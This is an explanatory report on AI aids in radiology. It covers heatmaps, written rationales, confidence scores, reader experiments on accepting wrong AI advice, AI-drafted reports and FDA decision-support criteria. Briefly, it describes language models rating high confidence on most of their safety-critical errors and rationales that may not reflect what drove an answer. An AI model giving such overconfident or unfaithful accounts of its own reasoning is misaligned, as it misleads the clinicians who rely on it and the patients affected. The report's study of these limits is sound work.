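With only two grids, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with the values 4 and 1 would get 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appear bright. A cell with the values 1 and 5 would get −0.5, which the software sets to 0, and stay dark. The software then stretches the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each of the heatmap's seven columns covers 5 cm, so the heatmap can't outline a 7 mm nodule. The colours usually show only how areas of the same image compare, so a finding the model barely detected can look as red as an obvious one.

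A heatmap shows where the score came from, not whether the finding is real. If a model mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, the heatmap will probably be brightest over the vessel, just as it would be over a real nodule in the same place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution. In networks that average each grid just before computing the final score, the heatmap (before negative totals are set to zero) is the score divided among the cells, apart from a constant. It therefore can't provide an independent check on the score.

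The same paper tests how accurately heatmaps locate findings. The researchers trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there and at hospitals in California and Vietnam. For 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time for the better model and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists' own marks fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

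Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps could be used to identify false findings. They measured how much of the heat fell on the chest, because a model that relies on the edge of the image is probably relying on something irrelevant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 for the two models at the original hospital. The models' confidence, measured as the distance between a finding's score and the cut-off for reporting it, scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to a check based on confidence never improved the check meaningfully, and for the better model it made the check worse at the Vietnamese hospitals. Chest-centred heatmaps tended to accompany correct findings there, whereas at the original hospital they had accompanied wrong ones slightly more often.

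At the Vietnamese hospitals, 56.6% of the better model's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half whose heatmaps were most centred on the chest lowered it to 50.3%. No radiologist took part in this comparison. A radiologist can see that a bright patch lies over a rib or a vessel, which a measure of heat inside the chest does not capture, so heatmaps may help radiologists more than they helped in this comparison.

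### What rationales and confidence scores leave open

A written rationale gives reasons for an output, such as "the nodule has spiky edges, which suggests cancer". In Kayser and colleagues' system, the model first predicts a finding and then writes a rationale for it in a style learned from radiology reports. It would do the same for a wrong prediction. Other models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the steps they write may still leave out whatever determined the answer.

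Like a citation, a rationale can be correct without being faithful. The edges may really be spiky even though the model relied on the patient's age. Kayser and colleagues also distinguish both qualities from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the rationale. A radiologist can check the edges on the scan but can't check faithfulness by reading.

A confidence score is a number, such as 90%, that software attaches to an output. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 findings scored at 90% are real. The radiologist still doesn't know which 10 or so are false. Calibrated scores can also fail to separate real findings from false ones. If 70% of a system's findings are real and it scores every finding at 70%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help the radiologist decide which findings to doubt.

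Scores can also shift when software moves to a new hospital. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, the better model still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs well above those without it at the Californian hospital. But at the cut-off chosen for the original hospital, it detected only 0.8% of these cases, down from 42.4%.

A language model can also rate its own confidence, but there is even less reason to trust that rating. When researchers had three older models answer simulated questions about radiology reports, the models rated their confidence at least 8 out of 10 for most of their safety-critical errors. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

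### Experiments with heatmaps and boxes

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, who published it in *European Radiology* in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved the AI's suggested category one step up or down in 30% of cases. AuntMinnieEurope reports the counts.

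| Wrong advice | Followed without heatmaps | Followed with heatmaps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown after a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced radiologists improved most with heatmaps, following 20.0% of wrong suggestions instead of 41.7%. The most experienced radiologists still followed about one in six wrong suggestions when they had heatmaps.

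The researchers' statistical model gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. When advice was shown first, the model estimates that the odds of following a wrong suggestion were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without them. From a starting rate of 36.1%, that would be a fall to about 24%, compared with 17.8% in the raw counts. On mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% for radiologists working alone to 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, but some or all of that gain may come from the advice rather than the heatmaps.

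Other experiments have found less benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, all going through the conditions in the same order. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists often looked at the heatmap before the AI's suggestion, but their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

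An older and much larger experiment cast doubt on image explanations as a safeguard. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of breathing failure with chest X-rays. Their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A model deliberately made to be systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

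The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points, and even that may be chance, because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues can't rule out a moderate benefit, but the explanations clearly did not recover all the lost points. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased, and people who don't suspect a bias are less likely to look for signs of it in a heatmap.

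In 2022, a team at Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, and published the results in 2024. The physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a box around the relevant part of the X-ray, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from another patient.

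When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those shown example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to be conclusive. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they were shown a box, even if the advice was wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. Every physician received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box is better than no explanation.

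A bad heatmap can also make readers distrust a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which all eight readers judged a lesion harmless before the AI correctly identified it as cancer. Seven of the eight thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose this case as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

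### Experiments with written rationales

The chest imaging experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, measured how the quality of a rationale affected ten readers. The readers first diagnosed 100 cases alone, then saw suggestions from one of two language models, assigned at random. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the cases came from a teaching collection and readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

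AuntMinnie reports that better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, a reader who would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones would, with better rationales, reject about 16% of the correct ones and accept about 42% of the incorrect ones.

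In a case where the rationale helped, a diabetic patient had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. The model suggested this diagnosis and linked it to a ring-shaped pattern on successive CT images. Three of five readers had been wrong on their own, and all five were right after seeing the suggestion. The rationale for the wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, which four of five readers accepted, was also specific. It described a well-defined nodule between the ribs and the lining of the lung that took up contrast dye strongly. The patient had a different tumour that starts in that lining, so a specific description can fit the scan and still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

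Kayser and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more controlled comparison. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays in random order, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays. Across all cases, no condition was significantly better than another.

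But when the AI was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The text was most harmful when it combined mostly correct information with a wrong diagnosis. In those cases, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate on average when it gave heatmaps than when it gave text, although the same model made every prediction. A hospital that chose the explanation format its doctors preferred could easily pick the one that misleads them most.

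Heatmaps and text together did best when right advice came with an accurate explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, but a radiologist can't know in advance which cases those are.

Radiologists in an American experiment seemed to benefit from explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just a diagnosis.

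But the reasoning did little to help radiologists reject wrong answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis with only a brief text did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. The rates were much higher with ranked lists, at 63.3% and 80.0%. A list of five may look complete, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists then stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

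Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often in that format, on 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the first diagnosis in the list. The 30.4% therefore comes from only the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong with step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. They point out that this removes the cases where the format mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is decent evidence that reasoning helps radiologists use a mostly accurate model, but weak evidence that it helps them spot errors.

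### Why the results differ

A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, identified 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. The experiments above differ in several ways that could explain such mixed results.

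| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Source of wrong advice | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Heatmap or none | Researchers moved the category one step | Lower with heatmaps |
| Song and colleagues | 10 readers of chest imaging | Better or worse rationales | Models' own errors | Higher with better rationales |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | Heatmap, text, both or neither | Model's own errors | Higher with text than with heatmaps |
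| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Reasoning, ranked list, plain diagnosis or no AI | Model's own errors | Highest with ranked lists |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Image explanation or none | Model with a deliberate bias | No clear change in accuracy |

The findings of Pesapane and Song are compatible. Pesapane compared heatmaps against no explanation, while Song compared good rationales against poor ones. Readers may take a poor rationale as a sign that something is wrong, so it may be that rationales help overall while readers still accept more errors as the writing improves. Song's experiment can't test this because no group saw the suggestions without rationales.

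A radiologist can compare a heatmap with the scan in seconds, and a bright patch over normal tissue is a reason for doubt. A rationale is harder to check because it is an argument. The results of Kayser and colleagues fit this account and are the best evidence on the point because the same people used both formats. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* concerned software that grades how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation helped users check individual lesions but not the logic used to derive a stage from them.

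**Order of the readings.** Pesapane's radiologists always used heatmaps last, after reading each mammogram twice. The month between readings made them less likely to remember particular cases, but they may still have become more practised or more suspicious of the AI. Without a group that used heatmaps earlier, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps. The neurosurgeons followed the same order and their overall accuracy barely improved in the last round, which suggests that practice alone doesn't always produce a large effect. But measuring only overall accuracy could have missed a change in how often they followed wrong advice.

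The planted error of one category is small and plausible, so it should be hard to notice. It is also an odd error for a heatmap to reveal, because moving a lesion from "probably benign" to "suspicious" changes the lesion's assessment but not its location. One possible explanation is that the researchers altered the category but kept the model's original heatmap, which might then clash with the altered advice. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and offers no such clue.

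**Expertise.** Greater expertise made Song's readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Most participants in the other experiments where explanations did poorly were not radiologists, so those results may overstate the danger for specialists. Specialists also have less to gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that AI annotations clearly improved chest X-ray reading by emergency and internal medicine doctors but improved radiologists' reading only slightly. However, at Johns Hopkins, when the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than example images did only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped other physicians more only if it reported high confidence.

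In Song's study, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. The two setups therefore differed in model, input and accuracy all at once. When GPT-5 was wrong, its rationale could still repeat a radiologist's accurate description, whereas GPT-4o could misread the image from the start. Some of the persuasive power of the better rationales may have come from the radiologists' descriptions, which an AI system that drafts a report directly from a scan doesn't have.

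### What this means for checking a draft

The experiments agree that explanations change how readily people accept AI output, and that the change can be for the worse. Explanations can help when a flaw is visible, such as a heatmap over normal tissue, but a wrong diagnosis can come with a rationale full of true statements. None of the experiments supports treating a convincing explanation as evidence that the output is right.

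In most of these studies, participants also gave only one category, one diagnosis or a judgment about one suggested finding per case, while a draft report contains many statements. A nodule the model missed has no heatmap, rationale or evidence link, even if the model scored it just below the cut-off.

Confidence scores could help with some of these omissions if software displayed them for findings it did not report. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, distance from the cut-off separated missed abnormalities from true negatives with scores of 0.70 to 0.84. It was less effective at separating real from false findings among those the models reported. Many of the missed abnormalities fell just below the cut-off. A displayed score would not help with a nodule that the model scored very low.

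## Are signed reports better or worse when the radiologist starts from an AI draft?

On average, signed reports that start from an AI draft seem about as accurate as other reports, perhaps slightly more so, and radiologists finish them sooner. But most of the evidence comes from teams that built the software, and very little of it covers what happens to patients whose draft was wrong.

### Everyday use at Northwestern

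Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, gave some of its radiologists AI drafts in live practice from November 2023 to April 2024. Its researchers built the model, which drafts reports for plain X-rays of any part of the body. It uses the new images, one earlier study and a few details such as the reason for the examination. A draft is ready in about three seconds, and the radiologist can open it as a template in the usual reporting software.

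In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists wrote before they first used the model. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds (15.5%). The saving of 29.4 seconds has a wide margin of error, plus or minus 21.5 seconds. Radiologists in the same departments who did not use the model got no faster over the period, so a general speed-up probably does not explain the difference.

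Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports, half from each group, without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. They detected no difference in clinical accuracy or in how often the reports left something out. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports that began as AI drafts and 16 of the others.

This is reassuring, but a modest harm could have gone undetected. If the serious error rate were 4.4% in both groups of 400 reports, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly three percentage points between them. The correction counts include only errors that somebody spotted, and a missed nodule may go unnoticed for years. Radiologists also chose the template themselves, so they could have discarded a poor draft and started again, which would have kept that scan out of the drafted group. Eight of the 14 researchers reported patents or patent applications.

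The radiologists edited the drafts, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other X-rays. These counts don't distinguish corrected errors from changes of style.

In a separate test, the team had software search the draft reports for 97,651 X-rays for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that radiologists had reported and phoned through to the treating team. The flags typically appeared 24 seconds after the examination, while the radiologists' calls came after about 24 minutes. One patient had gone home because the preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. A draft might well have helped in that case. However, the radiologists' final reports served as the reference, so the test could not detect a pneumothorax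 that both the software and the radiologist missed.

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes the Northwestern team's follow-up with 52,230 CT studies, which again compared AI-drafted reports with earlier ones by the same radiologists.

### Aidoc's comparison of 20,000 cases

The most favourable accuracy result comes from Aidoc, which makes First Read, a still-investigational program that drafts a full report from the images. In November 2026 Aidoc announced preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialist radiologists judged the signed reports without knowing which involved First Read.

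The reviewers found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. That is two fewer discrepancies per 100 CT reports and 1.5 fewer per 100 X-ray reports. The company presents these differences as relative reductions of 45% and 31%.

How much of this to credit to the software depends on how scans came to be read with or without it. Suppose that radiologists make significant errors on 2% of simple CT scans and 6% of complex ones, and that First Read has no effect at all. If 90% of the scans read with First Read were simple and only 40% of the others were, the error rates would be:

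with First Read: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%

without First Read: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%

An imbalance that large seems unlikely in a study of this size, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. So could a difference in skill between the radiologists who used First Read and those who didn't. Random allocation would guard against both problems, but hiding the source of each report from the reviewers doesn't address either. The reviewers also started from a finished report, so they may have overlooked some omissions in either group.

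### Trials with less experienced readers

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial that randomized radiologists, not scans. The researchers, who had built the model, assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report. Expert raters gave the AI group's reports an average of 4.36 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the other group's.

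The AI group also diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients, while the other group, reading the same X-rays, diagnosed it in 36.1%, a difference of about 48 people. The researchers think the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn an uncertain phrase such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into a firm diagnosis. The extra diagnoses may be an improvement, but the trial had no CT scan or other independent test to show how many were right. Raters may simply prefer firm statements to hedged ones.

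With only ten radiologists in each group, differences in ability could also explain some of the gap. Senior radiologists revised both versions before release, so the scores apply to the juniors' reports, not the ones patients received.

Khoobi and colleagues ran an eye-tracking experiment that compared free text, an empty template and a template filled in by AI. They also measured accuracy by scoring how well each reader's entries agreed with the majority view of six expert radiologists, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

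| Reporting method | Agreement with experts | Time per X-ray |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| AI-filled template | 0.71 | 25 seconds |
| AI alone | 0.81 | – |

The eight readers did better with the AI's help than on their own, but the AI alone did best. On balance, their edits must have replaced good entries with worse ones. Six of the eight reported low trust in the AI, which the researchers had told them was still in development and could make mistakes.

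The result shows that review can make a good draft worse, but not that the hospital could do without the readers. They were all residents or medical students, and the AI had trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital. The template covered only a handful of findings that the AI could grade, and had no field for a pneumothorax or a broken rib. German and European public bodies funded the study, so this is one of the few results here without an obvious commercial interest.

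### The pilot with planted errors

In an early pilot, Acosta and colleagues planted errors in half of their simulated drafts. Finished reports still averaged slightly fewer significant errors when readers started from a draft (0.27) than when they started from a normal template (0.38).

Drafting looks better in those averages than in a count of flawed reports. Only a few combinations of whole-number error counts fit the published means and standard deviations. From these, seven of the 30 reports that began as AI drafts must have contained at least one significant error, compared with six or seven of the 29 that began as templates. The shares of flawed reports were therefore almost equal, and the average was lower for drafts because their flawed reports contained fewer errors each.

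GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, and half of the drafts had errors planted in them. The other half repeated what a radiologist had already found, which real drafting software can't do. The readers' typical time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts, although one of the three took longer on average. The readers rated their likelihood of recommending the system to colleagues at 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

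### What the time savings can hide

Several other studies report much larger time savings than Northwestern's. In a study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, described in HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* and AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, first alone and later with drafts from AIRead. Sensitivity rose for some findings, such as a widened central chest (from 84.3% to 90.8%). The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the software's developer.

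In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists tested the CT model that did best in the comparison with an all-normal template. They reported taking half as long when they could copy and edit its drafts. The paper presents this as a preliminary impression and calls for separate tests of accuracy and safety.

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The second time, commercial software listed possible findings, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each one to build the report.

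| Study | Without AI | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, X-rays | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-powered system, chest X-rays | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | 18% |
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT | 573 s | 435 s | 24% |
| Hong and colleagues, chest X-rays | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% |
| *NV-Reason-CT*, CT | 26.25 min | 13.13 min | 50% |
| Sridharan and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2 min | 32 s | 73% |

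The two smallest time savings come from studies of radiologists reporting on new patients. Hong's and Sridharan's readers had always seen the same images without the AI before reading them with it. In Singapore, the times were also recorded by two different computer systems. A department that adopts drafting should probably expect a saving closer to 15% than 70%.

Harrison.ai's figures are among the optimistic ones. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study (plausible range 43% to 54%). It also reports that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, averaged over 14 types of important finding. A radiologist would still have to distinguish those findings from any false ones. The 63% also doesn't account for abnormalities that the radiologist would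 have caught but the draft omits. The software is for investigational use only.

Which X-rays radiologists save time on matters as much as how much time they save. In the Singapore study, they took a median of only 12 seconds over X-rays the AI had classed as normal, a group that would include any X-ray on which the AI missed every abnormality. Twelve seconds isn't necessarily careless, since radiologists in another study, of 18,680 chest X-rays, took 13.1 seconds over normal ones without AI and 10.8 with it. But in that study too, the whole saving came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing.

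The Singapore radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in only 3.1%. Perhaps the AI listed too many findings and missed few, or perhaps the radiologists checked the listed findings carefully and searched less for others. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

A Munich study of four commercial detection tools, which do not write drafts, shows that speed and confidence are poor measures of accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three of the five radiologists read faster with AI and four felt more confident, but none of the tools consistently improved accuracy. Some combinations of radiologist and tool produced more false positives.

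### A simple model of the final error rate

These mostly good averages seem to conflict with the experiments in which radiologists often went along with wrong output. They can be reconciled with a little arithmetic. Let E be the share of signed reports with a clinically significant error:

E = w·m + (1 − w)·i

Here w is the share of drafts with a significant error, m is the share of those flawed drafts whose error survives review, and i is the share of sound drafts that the radiologist spoils, for instance by deleting a real finding. Drafting helps if E is lower than the error rate without drafts, u. Rearranging the formula gives the highest m at which drafting still breaks even:

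m = (u − (1 − w)·i) / w

Let u be 4.4%, the rate for unassisted CT reports in Aidoc's comparison. If 10% of drafts are flawed and radiologists introduce errors into 1% of the sound ones, drafting helps as long as radiologists sign fewer than (4.4 − 0.9) / 10, or 35%, of the flawed drafts without correcting the error. The 10% and 1% are assumptions, and the limit is very sensitive to them.

| Flawed drafts (w) | Limit for m if i = 1% | Limit for m if i = 3% |
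|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | 35% | 17% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 6.5% |

The earlier experiments don't show which side of the limit a real department would be on. Senior radiologists missed about 11% of planted errors when proofreading, while primary care doctors editing AI-drafted messages left two-thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected. At an 11% miss rate, drafting would be worthwhile with 20% of drafts flawed and i at 1%, but at a two-thirds miss rate it would be harmful even with 10% flawed.

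The rate of flawed drafts is also hard to estimate. For chest X-rays, it could be around 5% if we count only serious errors by the best models, or 18.5% if we count every missed finding in the systematic review by Huang and colleagues. Most CT models did far worse.

### Why a good average can hide harm

Suppose again that w is 10% and i is 1%, and that 15% of the flawed drafts get through. The final error rate would then be 2.4%, the same as for First Read's CT reports. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients, assuming unaided errors are spread evenly among them.

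| | Patients | Errors without drafts | Errors with drafts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound draft | 900 | 39.6 | 9 |
| Flawed draft | 100 | 4.4 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 | 24 |

Drafting nearly halves the total number of errors but more than triples the number among the 100 patients whose drafts were flawed. If a study reported only the total, drafting would look like a clear success, as it would be for most patients.

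The even spread is the weakest assumption here, because a scan that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. If radiologists working alone would have made 15 errors on those 100 scans, the flawed drafts would have added none. But difficulty does not seem to explain everything, because the Nottingham mammography readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they read with the AI than when they read alone.

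In the model, the effect of drafting depends heavily on the share of AI drafts that contain errors, which is high in laboratory experiments. With 40% of drafts flawed and i at 1%, drafting raises the error rate unless radiologists catch more than nine in ten of the flawed drafts. The same radiologists might do well with a product that is wrong 5% of the time. Laboratory experiments are therefore more informative about m, while large comparisons such as Aidoc's estimate E.

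A single m also averages over different types of error. Suppose half the flawed drafts contain a false finding and half omit a real one, and that false findings survive review 10% of the time and omissions 50%. The average m is 30%, just under the 35% limit, but five in six surviving errors are omissions. The formula also gives a missed cancer the same weight as any other significant error.

The share of wrong drafts that radiologists fail to correct (m) is unlikely to stay fixed as the software improves, because radiologists who rarely see a bad draft may check less carefully. Suppose the share of drafts with errors (w) fell from 20% to 5% while m rose from 10% to 40%, and radiologists still introduced errors into 1% of correct drafts (i). The error rate in signed reports would rise slightly, from 2.8% to 2.95%, even though the drafts were much better.

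A hospital could measure these quantities instead of assuming them. Northwestern's system already stores every draft alongside the final report. A hospital with such records could ask radiologists who have seen neither version to read a random sample of the scans. It could then compare their readings with both versions to count the flawed drafts, the errors that survived review, and the sound drafts that review made worse.

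## How does US device regulation treat drafting software and the radiologist's review?

In the United States, software that drafts a report from a scan is a medical device, even if a radiologist carefully reviews the draft. Software that only summarises findings a radiologist has dictated can largely avoid device regulation, partly because the radiologist can correct the summary. As of early December 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorised any product that drafts reports from images.

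### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory tests.
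2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a developer may try to satisfy the criteria in another way. The criteria also apply to each function separately. *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a product that combines speech recognition, AI-generated findings, measurements and AI-generated impressions. In such a product, a function that writes an impression from dictated text could fall outside device regulation, while one that measures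 a nodule would be a device.

### Software that analyses the image

Criterion 1 has no exception for software whose output a doctor checks. The FDA considers analysis to include enhancing an image, taking a measurement, distinguishing normal structures from abnormal ones, and determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. A model that drafts findings from a chest CT does most of these things. Even software that offers a ranked list of possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks on the scan is a device.

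The FDA treats information from a scan differently once it is in words. A radiology report that describes a BI-RADS category 4 lesion counts as medical information, which software may analyse under criterion 2. The same applies to a summary of the output of legally marketed detection software.

This leaves it unclear whether software that assembles a draft from other software's findings counts as a device. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes one such tool, on sale since June. Presto takes findings from AI models that a practice has chosen and puts them into a draft in the radiologist's own template. If such a tool handles only text from legally marketed detectors, it might not count as a device, even though the draft began with an AI system reading the scan. But the FDA generally accepts a device's results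 as medical information only if the user follows the device's labelling. Labelling for a detector that marks suspicious areas may not cover turning those marks into sentences in a report. None of the FDA's examples covers a full draft assembled this way.

### What independent review requires

Criterion 4 concerns whether the radiologist can check why the software made a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or corrupted. The FDA also recommends putting the most useful information first, so that the user isn't overloaded.

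The FDA gives an example of software that counts as a device only because its users get too little information about it. The software analyses a patient's record and latest mammography report, but not the images, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and users have plenty of time to consider the options. However, they can't tell which information the software considered, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which factors most influenced its recommendations.

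The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet criterion 4, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. Partly for this reason, the FDA regulates software that uses a radiologist's findings in a suspected stroke to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre.

The FDA bases this on automation bias, which it expects to get worse when decisions are urgent. Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, criticises this reasoning in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. It points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper for its concern. That paper is weak support, but the experiments with radiologists described earlier support the general concern about automation bias. The evidence that urgency makes it worse is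 weaker, since the pathology experiment gave mixed results on time pressure.

The time test also depends on the urgency of the task, not on the radiologist's workload. A routine follow-up CT is not urgent, so a tool that summarises its findings could pass even if the radiologist has a hundred other reports to sign that day. The FDA doesn't specify how much time is enough for a review.

### Two drafting tools for the same nodule

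Two tools could draft the same impression for the earlier patient with the stable 7 mm nodule, both recommending a follow-up scan according to a published guideline. One works from the radiologist's dictated findings, while the other finds and measures the nodule itself. The FDA discusses a very similar pair, in which the tool that works only from findings proposes a summary to be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a health professional.

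| Criterion | Tool that summarises dictated findings | Tool that also reads the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No image analysis | Met, because the input is text | Not met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Not met for the image |
| 3. Supports judgment | A single recommendation fails, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules | Probably not met if the draft gives a specific diagnosis |
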